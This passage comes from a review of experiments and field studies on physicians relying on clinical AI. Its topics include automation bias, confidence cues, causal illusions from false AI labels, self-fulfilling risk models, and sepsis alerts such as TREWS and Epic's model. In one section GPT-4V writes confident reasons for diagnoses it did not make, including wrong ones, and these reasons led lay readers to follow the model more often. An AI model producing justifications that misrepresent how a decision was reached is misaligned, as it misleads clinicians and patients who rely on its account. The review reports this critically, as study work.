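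The difficulty of the task is a simpler explanation. A wrong prediction can greatly lower the accuracy of physicians who are right 73% of the time. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time would miss most diagnoses anyway, so copying a wrong prediction can barely lower their score. The measure of deference in the skin experiment has the same problem. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of missing both of two images on which the AI was wrong, so she could easily be counted as deferential.

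Expertise may still offer some protection. Xu and colleagues also gave the skin task to 320 medical students, who were somewhat more likely than the physicians to be deferential to the AI. The students are a fairer comparison than the study's 623 lay participants, who had the much easier task of telling melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole. But the gap between students and physicians was small, and biased predictions misled professional clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

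The physicians in the skin experiment lost far more accuracy by not using the AI's correct advice. The AI was right on about 79% of images, but even with its help, the physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right on only about 33%. They therefore put its correct diagnosis first less than half of the time. The correct diagnosis was among their three choices on about 60% of images, so some physicians put it second or third. This caution led them to miss many correct answers, though it would be sensible with an unreliable model.

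Expertise could also determine whether a physician can use an explanation. A radiologist reading a scan can compare each step of the explanation with what she sees, while a primary care physician who rarely recognises a skin disease has less to compare it with. This could be partly why explanations looked more useful in radiology, but neither experiment tested this by giving specialists and non-specialists the same cases and explanations.

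The researchers also produced the two kinds of prose explanation differently. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 made the diagnosis and wrote the steps. In the skin experiment, a separate image model made the diagnosis, and the researchers asked GPT-4V to explain it, even when it was wrong. GPT-4V could not report why the image model had chosen the diagnosis, so it could only write a justification for it. In one case, GPT-4V wrote that a harmless mole was a melanoma because its two halves did not match. Explanations of this kind do little to help a reader tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one, because the LLM will justify either.

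The results for lay people fit this account. Seeing GPT-4V's reasons raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the model was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Seeing only the prediction raised it by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6 points, respectively. The reasons increased the benefit and the harm by roughly the same proportion, which suggests that they led people to follow the model more often but did not help them judge when to follow it.

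GPT-4V's reasons did seem to help physicians judge when they were likely to be right. Physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy without AI (a correlation of 0.08), but moderately correlated with it when they saw the reasons (0.49). This could benefit patients even if physicians' first answers are no better, because a physician who knows she is likely to be wrong can ask a specialist. Physicians could not do this in the experiment, which gave them only photographs.

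Format best explains why radiologists so often accepted the list's wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so physicians stop considering others. In this experiment, asking an LLM for several possibilities constrained physicians more than asking for one answer did. The results on prose reasons conflict less than they seem to, because one was not significant and the other depended partly on a more accurate model. None of these experiments found that physicians rejected wrong advice significantly more often when shown reasons or heat maps than when shown the AI's answer alone.

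### Forming an opinion before seeing the advice

A physician who writes down her own diagnosis first has something to compare with the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning when participants saw the AI's advice. Some gave a diagnosis, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. Others saw the advice from the start, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden.

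Seeing the advice first increased the share of deferential physicians most, by 19 percentage points, when the advice came with GPT-4V's reasons. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from lead author Orson Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, concludes that physicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. But the physicians' final accuracy was about the same in either order. Xu and colleagues report that seeing the advice first led to worse results when the AI was wrong. If so, the similar overall accuracy suggests that it led to better results when the AI was right.

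An experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists tested this trade-off more directly. Those who recorded a provisional reading before they saw the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right, so committing first made them reject correct advice more often. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The sample was small and the patients were animals, but the result is plausible, since people who have put an opinion on record may want to defend it.

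This independence, like overriding in general, helps only when the system is wrong often enough. Spitzer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. A physician who hasn't thought of a rare disease can benefit from hearing about it early.

The order in which the physician and the AI give their opinions may matter less when their reasoning is then compared. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a customised GPT system. The clinician and the system each assessed the case, and the system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when it came second, which was not a significant difference. They scored 75% with conventional resources alone.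 These averages don't measure whether either order led clinicians to reject correct advice more often.

A physician who commits to a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation can also tell when the two differ enough to need a closer look, even when nobody knows which dose is right. Diagnostic experiments can't show whether this would improve patients' outcomes.

### Warning physicians which advice to doubt

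Another remedy is to tell physicians where the advice is most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half saw only the recommendations, while the other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating for each recommendation, shown with a coloured light.

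According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating determined the colour of the light. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green meant all three models were fully confident. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and produce a red light. Even a green light came with a standard warning about relying on AI.

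Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the combination helped in these cases, though the effect could be small. The score is not directly comparable with the first trial's. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial records, the most accurate top diagnosis earned 18 points and each supporting finding earned one, so the score depended mostly on the final diagnosis. In the first trial's registration, the top diagnosis earned at most two points.

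The overall gain does not show whether the cues also made physicians reject correct advice. They may have, because a red light can appear beside a correct recommendation. A hypothetical split shows why this matters. Suppose the cues raised scores by 20 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by 5 when it was right. With three wrong recommendations out of six, the average gain would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what the trial found. In a hospital where one recommendation in ten is wrong, the same cues would lower the average score by 2.5 points:

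(0.1 × 20) − (0.9 × 5) = −2.5.

If the cues did not lower physicians' scores when the advice was correct, the trial's result would imply a gain of about 15 points when the advice was wrong, and the average gain in that hospital would be about 1.5 points. Reporting scores separately for correct and wrong advice would show whether the cues lowered scores when the advice was correct.

The trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. A physician who sees a general accuracy figure is reminded that ChatGPT makes mistakes but doesn't learn where they are. The coloured light gives her new information about the particular case, because it is in effect a second opinion from three LLMs. Physicians who improved by trusting the light would have replaced one form of reliance on AI with another. That may still be better for patients, but such an improvement would be weaker support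 for the trial's suggestion that the cues preserve clinical judgement.

The same cues would be harder to use for treatment, because most sepsis doses have no comparable accuracy figure. A light based on agreement between models could still show a physician that other models recommend a different dose, but not how often such a disagreement means the recommended dose is wrong.

Even in diagnosis, the light may work less well on an LLM's own mistakes than on those the researchers planted. They altered three of ChatGPT's recommendations, so the rating models had a good chance of disagreeing with the altered versions. When an LLM makes its own mistake, other LLMs trained on similar text may make the same one, and the physician could then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

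## Learning from treatment outcomes when a model guides treatment

A physician who cannot follow a model's reasoning might still learn from experience whether its advice is good, but she would need more than a count of the patients who recover when she treats them as it recommends. Some patients recover without the treatment, so the count does not measure the treatment's effect.

### The comparison behind a treatment effect

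The effect of a treatment is the difference between two recovery rates:

effect = recovery rate among treated patients − recovery rate among comparable untreated patients.

If 70% of patients recover with a drug and 20% recover without it, the drug's effect is the difference, 50 percentage points. If 70% recover either way, the drug has no effect, but a physician who gives it to everyone will still see most patients recover. Psychologists use the same subtraction to study how people learn about causes, as *When Success Is Not Enough* explains.

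Treated patients have to be compared with similar untreated patients because physicians choose whom to treat. If physicians give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, the treated patients may die more often than the untreated ones even when the drug helps. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the drug at random.

A physician who follows a model's classification of patients cannot compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, even if she remembers every case. Suppose a drug raises every patient's chance of recovery from 20% to 70%, but a model wrongly labels half of patients as insensitive to it. If she treats only the patients labelled sensitive, 70% of them recover, compared with 20% of the others. The labels appear correct, but labels assigned by coin toss would have produced the same result. To discover the mistake, she would have to treat some of the patients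 labelled insensitive.

Medicine had a version of this problem before AI, since a guideline that everyone follows also leaves few untreated patients for comparison. But physicians' habits usually differ, and researchers can learn something from the differences. The AI Clinician learned its sepsis doses from records of this varied treatment. If every intensive care unit followed its recommendations, later records would contain few other doses for comparison.

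### Two experiments with false labels

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians who are free to make the comparison notice that labels are wrong. They recruited people online who said they worked as doctors. After exclusions, the first experiment had 105 participants, with an average of 13 years of experience, and the second had 118, with an average of 11 years.

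Participants imagined treating a rare disease with a drug whose effectiveness was still unproven. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, participants decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

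The labels had no connection to how patients responded. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the correct rating was 0:

| Experiment and label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, highly sensitive | 0.893 | 69.5 | 50 |
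| First, less sensitive | 0.557 | 51 | 50 |
| Second, highly sensitive | 0.783 | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, less sensitive | 0.368 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients labelled highly sensitive and thought it worked better for them. In the first experiment, this deprived some of the other patients of an effective drug. An average physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive, and as a result about five fewer of them recovered.

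The ratings barely differ between the two experiments, although the drug was effective in one and useless in the other. The researchers recruited different participants for each experiment, but in the same way. The similar ratings suggest that the physicians paid little attention to how often untreated patients recovered. Their ratings for highly sensitive patients were also close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have rated how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. This cannot fully explain the ratings, because treated patients recovered just as often in the other group, where the ratings were about 20 points lower.

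### How a useless drug came to look effective

The treatment rates show roughly what an average physician saw in the second experiment:

| Label | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Less sensitive | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 |

She saw about 16 treated patients recover in the group labelled highly sensitive and about 8 in the other. If she counted only successes, the drug would seem to work twice as well in the first group, but the recovery rate among treated patients was 70% in both. She also saw about 13 of 19 untreated patients recover in the second group, which was good evidence that patients did not need the drug.

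Psychologists call her mistake a causal illusion, which *Reducing the causal illusion* defines as the belief that one event causes another when no such connection exists. According to Vinas and colleagues, it tends to arise when treatment and recovery are both frequent, because they then often coincide by chance. A label can strengthen the illusion by making treatment more frequent in one group.

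In the second experiment, physicians who gave the drug to more patients rated it higher. The correlation was 0.57 for patients labelled less sensitive and 0.23 for those labelled highly sensitive. But physicians who came to believe in the drug could also have given it more often as a result.

An earlier experiment with 99 internet users helps to separate these explanations. *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025) used the same task, with an effective drug and equally false labels, but randomly gave participants a scarce or an ample budget. Those with a scarce budget treated fewer of the patients labelled barely sensitive and rated the drug less effective for them. Because the budgets were random, treating fewer patients probably did lower the ratings. But participants with an ample budget treated patients with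 either label at similar rates and still thought the drug worked less well for those labelled barely sensitive. The label therefore seems to affect beliefs both directly and by influencing whom people treat.

Related research suggests that reminding people about fair comparisons would not be enough. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* found that telling people that chance had decided who received a drug did not weaken their causal illusions. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* found that teaching people how scientists test causes protected them only partially. Neither result shows how well such teaching would work for physicians using a clinical AI system.

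### Was it reasonable to trust the labels?

The physicians may have had good reason to trust the AI more than a few dozen cases. The instructions described the drug as unproven but did not say whether the AI was experimental or had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues think participants probably assumed someone had validated the AI. They also acknowledge that physicians may have been sensible to defer to it because they knew nothing else about the disease.

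This defence works fairly well for the labels. Suppose a physician is 90% confident in them and takes "less sensitive" to mean that only 40% of such patients will recover with the drug. She then sees 8 of 11 recover. That result is about 11 times as likely at a true recovery rate of 70% as at 40%, so her confidence should fall to about 45%, and she could reasonably remain unsure whether the labels were right.

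The defence is weaker for the physicians' ratings of the drug. Physicians in the second experiment knew the drug was unproven, and they saw untreated patients recover as often as treated ones. Trust in the AI could explain why they thought the drug worked better in one group, but an average rating of 67.6 for a useless drug is much harder to justify.

It is also difficult to tell how much of the illusion was due to AI. Each physician saw both labels in random order, so the labels caused the differences between the two groups of patients. But no physicians saw the same patients without labels, or with labels from a colleague or a guideline. People tend to overrate useless drugs when most patients recover anyway, so some of the illusion would probably have occurred without labels. The internet users in the 2025 experiment were misled by labels that had nothing to do with AI. Automation bias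 may therefore explain only part of the result. In the first experiment with physicians, how often they treated patients did not depend significantly on their attitudes towards AI or on how reliable they thought the classification was.

The task was also very artificial. Physicians had no medical history, test results or knowledge of how the drug worked, any of which might make them doubt a label on a real ward. But they learned each outcome immediately, and the drug in the first experiment had an unusually large effect. Real outcomes may take months, and many useful treatments help only a few patients in every hundred. A physician would need far more cases to detect such a small difference, and her patients would differ in many other ways. The experiments are good evidence that physicians can overlook a clear comparison, but they do not show how often this happens in practice.

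### When a prediction makes itself come true

In these experiments, the labels distorted how physicians interpreted the outcomes, but the data needed to correct the distortion were still there. A model that changes who gets treated can make its own predictions come true, so that the outcomes seem to confirm the model. Such predictions are called self-fulfilling.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital wants to use less radiotherapy in patients with end-stage cancer, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook and no longer receive radiotherapy, although it would have helped them most because fast-growing tumours respond better to it. They die sooner, which makes the model seem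 even more accurate than before.

A simpler example shows how large this effect can be. A hospital treats two groups of 100 patients, and 50 die in the first group and 20 in the second. A model correctly gives the first group a higher risk, but someone labels that group hopeless and the hospital stops treating it. Now 80 of its patients die, while the second group fares as before:

| | Deaths in the first group | Deaths in the second group | Total deaths | AUC |
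|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups treated | 50 | 20 | 70 | 0.66 |
| Only the second group treated | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0.80 |

As with the pneumonia models, the AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient who died and one who survived, in which the model ranks the patient who died higher, counting ties as half. When the hospital treated both groups, 70 patients died and 130 survived, giving 9,100 pairs. The model ranked 4,000 pairs correctly (50 × 80) and tied 4,100 pairs in which both patients were in the same group. The AUC was therefore (4,000 + 2,050)/9,100, or about 0.66. After the change, 100 patients died and 100 survived, and the AUC rose to (6,400 + 1,600)/10,000, or 0.80.

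The model improved on this common measure even though thirty more patients died. A physician would see that 80% of the patients labelled hopeless died and might reasonably conclude that the label was right. Because no one in that group was treated, she could not see how such patients fare with treatment.

### Why better accuracy can mean worse care

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns that a septic patient's blood pressure will soon fall. Physicians respond with fluid and a steroid, and the pressure stays up. The warning then looks like a false alarm, although the treatment it prompted may have prevented the drop.

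The same problem arises if the two-group example is reversed. If the hospital had initially treated neither group and then used the model to start treating the first group, deaths would fall from 100 to 70. The AUC would also fall, from 0.80 to 0.66, so the hospital might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in simple cases of this kind:

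| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The table works because treatment changes in only one of two groups, so a change in the AUC shows whether that group did better or worse. It assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that physicians previously treated either everyone or no one. Hospitals rarely meet these conditions, and the paper recommends the table only for judging models already in use that were never properly tested.

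The paper also suggests that successful treatment could explain some disappointing results from models in use, and mentions the independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model. This is possible in principle, but the effect would have to be very large. If the model had flagged 60 of every 100 patients who would have developed sepsis without treatment, treatment would have had to prevent sepsis in 40 of those 60 to lower the model's sensitivity to the observed 33%.

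Hospitals can learn more by checking calibration, which means comparing predicted risks with how often the outcome occurs. In the example, the model gave the first group a 50% risk and 80% died, which should have alerted the hospital. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the cases they consider, a model can stay well calibrated after its introduction only if it changes no treatments or changes them only where the change does not affect outcomes. Such a model is useless for deciding treatment. But researchers check calibration much less often than the AUC, and a hospital may attribute the extra deaths to sicker patients.

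Retraining the model on the new outcomes would remove even this warning. The retrained model would predict an 80% risk of death for the first group and again appear well calibrated. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical example, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with a stem-cell transplant and severe lung failure. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so such patients don't receive it and die. A later version of the model lowers their predicted chance to 0%. The hospital will not find out if ECMO has meanwhile improved enough to save some of them.

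### How likely this is in practice

Van Amsterdam and colleagues rely on proofs and simulated data, so their paper does not show how often clinical models have caused this kind of harm. Their simulations do show that it can happen without extreme treatment effects. There is also evidence from decisions after severe brain injury that physicians' own predictions can have similar consequences.

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a hypothetical patient, Hans, who is in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His physicians expect a very poor recovery and agree with his family to withdraw life support. He dies, so nobody can discover whether the prognosis was wrong. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that even if Hans would have died anyway, his physicians still cannot count his death as evidence that their prediction was accurate.

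Some patients recover even when their initial condition is very poor. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review, cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible coma score had a favourable outcome six months later. It also reports cases in which a hospital delayed withdrawing treatment to allow organ donation and the patient survived and recovered well. These cases show that an early poor prognosis can be wrong, but not how many other patients would have recovered with longer treatment. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding whether to withdraw treatment.

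An AI system could make this problem worse by applying the same mistaken prognosis in many hospitals. When only one physician is too pessimistic, her patients can still be compared with her colleagues' patients. However, a more accurate model could keep some physicians from withdrawing treatment too early, since *Burying our mistakes* reports that physicians tend to be too pessimistic about such patients.

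### Predicting outcomes with and without treatment

Part of the problem is that physicians cannot tell from a single risk figure which treatment it applies to. In the example with two groups, a 50% risk of death with treatment looked hopeless only because nobody knew that the risk would be 80% without it. If the model had given both figures, a physician could have seen that treatment would save 30 of every 100 patients.

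*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) recommends that developers state in advance which treatment decision a model is meant to support and predict outcomes accordingly. It criticises models that ignore treatment, simply add it as a predictor, or exclude patients because of the treatment they received. For example, if physicians mostly treated the sickest patients, a model with treatment as a predictor may wrongly indicate that treatment raises the risk of death. The pneumonia model that used asthma as a sign of low risk had a related flaw.

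Researchers can best estimate the two risks from a randomised trial. If they use ordinary records, they have to assume that the data include every important reason physicians chose a treatment. That assumption is doubtful for sepsis, where a reason such as a weak heart may barely show in the readings. Two risk figures are more useful than one, but they can also be more misleading if a physician mistakes a biased difference between them for the effect of the treatment.

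### Randomised trials

A drug trial can restore the comparison by randomly assigning patients to treatment or no treatment. For a model, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers may use it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Randomising caregivers or whole hospital units also makes physicians less likely to apply what they learned from the model to patients in the comparison group.

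Research on electronic alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, shows why randomisation matters. Hospitals introduced these alerts, which apply simple rules to a blood test, to prompt earlier treatment. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten non-randomised studies found better outcomes. Three randomised trials had less favourable results, and one of them found higher death rates with the alerts in non-teaching hospitals. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, though the alerts were associated with less worsening of the kidney injury.

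Trial data can also help researchers test which patients benefit, which the false labels in the experiments only appeared to show. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes a second analysis of the first randomised trial of kidney alerts, which had found no overall benefit. The second analysis suggested that older patients, women and patients with lower initial blood levels of creatinine, a waste product, might benefit most. Searching a trial for such groups often turns up differences that are due to chance, so researchers would need another trial to confirm these findings.

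The main practical obstacle to trials is their cost. Balcarcel and colleagues note that a trial can also take several years, during which patients and clinical practice may change enough to make the model outdated. Results from one hospital may not apply to another. Running a trial of every new version would be unrealistic, especially for models that developers update often.

Researchers could not ethically withhold a proven treatment from half of the patients to check a model's estimate of its effect, but they can more easily justify randomising access to a model whose benefit is unknown. Hospitals that expect the model to help can introduce it to clinics in a random order until all of them have it. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, eight groups of cancer clinics started using predictions this way, two groups at a time.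 This makes the trial more acceptable to the clinics that wait, but once every clinic uses the model, none are left for comparison.

### Showing the recommendation at random

A hospital can also randomize, for each patient, whether the software shows the physician its recommendation. The software still calculates and stores the hidden recommendations, so researchers can compare similar patients whose physicians did and did not see the recommendation.

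*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial with 15,965 patients. For a randomly selected group, the responsible physician received an AI report on the patient's electrocardiogram and a warning if the AI predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in this group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others.

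Such a comparison measures the effect of showing the advice, which differs from the effect of the treatment, but it can sometimes reveal both. Suppose that when physicians see the recommendation, 90% of patients receive a drug and 17% die, and that when physicians don't see it, 60% receive the drug and 20% die. For every 100 patients, showing the recommendation led to 30 more being treated and prevented 3 deaths. If it had no other effect on their care, the drug saved about one in ten of those 30 extra patients.

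This method is cheaper than a separate trial because the hospital's records supply most of the data. Its weakness is that the same physicians treat both groups. In the electrocardiogram trial, 39 physicians cared for all the patients. A physician who learns from the warnings may start to recognise similar patients without a warning, which would make the model's benefit look smaller than it is.

Such trials are ethically difficult because the hospital deliberately hides information that might help a patient. If the two groups in the electrocardiogram trial were about equal in size, about 56 patients who died might have lived had their physicians received the report. The trial was justified because nobody knew this beforehand. Continuing to hide the warnings after such a result would be much harder to defend.

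To update a model safely, developers may need some patients whose care it has not influenced. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes setting aside a small group of such patients, and shows how to choose its size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A group that is too small makes the updated score unreliable, which harms later patients, while one that is too large leaves more patients than necessary without the score's guidance. The calculation minimises total harm, but patients in the group still bear a risk mainly for others' benefit, which is a good reason to ask for their consent.

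### Recording untreated patients

The cheapest option is to record what the model recommended, what the physician did and why, and what happened to the patient. Records of patients who went untreated despite a recommendation are especially valuable because they can show what happens without the treatment. When a model labels patients hopeless, the scarce and valuable records are of those whom physicians treated anyway.

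*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports that physicians at one hospital continued treating some patients in a coma after cardiac arrest despite a poor prognosis. The researchers followed those who left hospital still in a coma or unresponsive, and found no unexpected late recoveries. This is some evidence that the hospital's pessimistic predictions were accurate. It is weaker evidence about predictions made in the first days, because the hospital usually observed patients for at least a week before deciding.

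*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests using cases of this kind when updating a model, and giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This should weaken the feedback, but it also leaves less data to learn from. If physicians almost always follow the model, there may be too few other cases to correct its errors.

Records also cannot make patients whose clinicians responded to an alert comparable to those whose clinicians did not. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* compared 1,409 patients whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an AI alert with 1,497 patients whom clinicians did not reassess or treat in that time. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. Responding to the alerts may have helped, but some patients may have had a cardiac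 arrest before clinicians could respond. Those patients would have counted in the second group and raised its rate. The researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients, but that would not necessarily remove this bias.

Recording what physicians already do raises fewer ethical problems than randomising, because it does not change anyone's treatment. But the records may lack cases that researchers need, and a physician should not create those cases by withholding a treatment she believes in, or by keeping a dying patient on a ventilator against his wishes to test a prognosis. When she has a good reason to depart from the model, however, recording that reason and the outcome gives the hospital evidence it would not get if she had followed the model.

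## Observations of AI systems in use in hospitals and clinics

In most of the experiments, physicians had to look at the AI system's advice because the researchers put it in front of them, whereas physicians on a real ward can leave it unread. Studies of systems in daily use show how often physicians do this and how their patients fare, though these studies usually lack a fair comparison group.

### Sepsis alerts that someone answers quickly

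Johns Hopkins University developed the sepsis warning system TREWS. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS replaced an alert at one community hospital that popped up whenever a patient had at least two signs of inflammation and one of organ damage. Clinicians respond to a TREWS alert by confirming or dismissing it.

The main study followed patients at five hospitals, 6,877 of whom met the criteria for sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, reports that patients died less often when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. After adjustment for other differences, their mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% lower in relative terms.

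Nobody assigned patients to a quick or slow response at random. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients who waited longer may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could have harmed them with or without the alert. A hypothetical example with two wards shows how much this could matter. Suppose 12% of septic patients die on a well-staffed ward and 20% on an overstretched one, however quickly anyone responds to the alert:

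| Ward | Quick responses | Deaths after a quick response | Slow responses | Deaths after a slow response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well staffed | 800 | 96 | 200 | 24 |
| Overstretched | 400 | 80 | 600 | 120 |
| Both | 1,200 | 176 (14.7%) | 800 | 144 (18.0%) |

The gap is again 3.3 points, even though quick responses saved nobody in this example. The researchers adjusted for as many factors as they could, but staffing on a particular night is hard to reconstruct from patients' records. Bias could also hide some of the benefit of a quick response, because clinicians respond fastest to patients who look very ill, and those patients are more likely to die.

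The study also compared quick and slow responses to the same software. Even if quick responses saved lives, some of the patients who got them would have received prompt attention without TREWS, so the 3.3 points do not measure the effect of introducing it.

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care, of which only three measured what happened in practice as well as accuracy. One of the three was a trial at a single centre in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to care with or without alerts from a machine learning model. With the alerts, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without them. Because the groups were assigned randomly, this is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, though faster antibiotics do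 not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

Bayesian Health, a company that grew out of the Johns Hopkins research, now sells TREWS to other hospitals. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an article from October 2026, says the system reduced deaths and credits the nurses and intensive care physicians who helped design it. Their involvement may well have made clinicians more willing to respond to its alerts, but the evidence on deaths still comes from a non-randomised comparison.

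### The two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records software to many US hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018. An independent test on 38,455 hospital stays found a sensitivity of 33% and an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic's own studies had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, with 922,754 patients or stays in total, and found an AUC of 0.65.

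One likely reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. When a physician suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the score rises and triggers an alert about what she already suspects. Because she has already acted, the alert gives her no more influence over the outcome. *When the algorithm passes the test* cites an evaluation in which the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in 63% when it had only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% when it had only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

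Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the alarm threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of septic patients:

| Health system | AUC | Score needed for an alarm | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Median warning before clinicians acted |
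|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

(The last column covers only the septic patients whom the model caught.)

The second version did better than the first in all four systems. It also seems to depend less on what physicians already suspect. The AUC fell by no more than 0.03 when Wong and colleagues counted only warnings that came before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. But these results leave out 10% to 30% of septic patients in each system, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available.

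The differences between hospitals also limit what a physician can learn about the model from experience. A score of 30 would set off an alarm in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. If she moves to a hospital with a different alarm threshold, what she has learned about a score of 30 may no longer apply, and the screen may not show that the threshold is different.

The software also raises many false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 when researchers judged it once per hospital stay, but 0.62 when they judged each prediction separately. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so a patient may set off many alarms long before she develops sepsis, and the per-stay method counts them all as one success. When researchers judged each alert separately,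 about 24 were false for every true one.

*When the algorithm passes the test* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. Ignoring the rest would do little harm if staff could tell which alerts mattered. If they could not, and the model caught a third of septic patients with one alert each, staff would acknowledge an alert for only about 4% of septic patients (0.13 × 0.33).

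As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, according to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues. More than 100 organisations still used the first. A physician at one of these organisations can ignore the weaker first version but usually can't replace it.

### Advice that physicians stop opening

Some systems give advice only when a physician asks for it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of one such system, SHAKED, which combines several LLMs to support decisions in an emergency department. The four-week trial included 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the system. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events.

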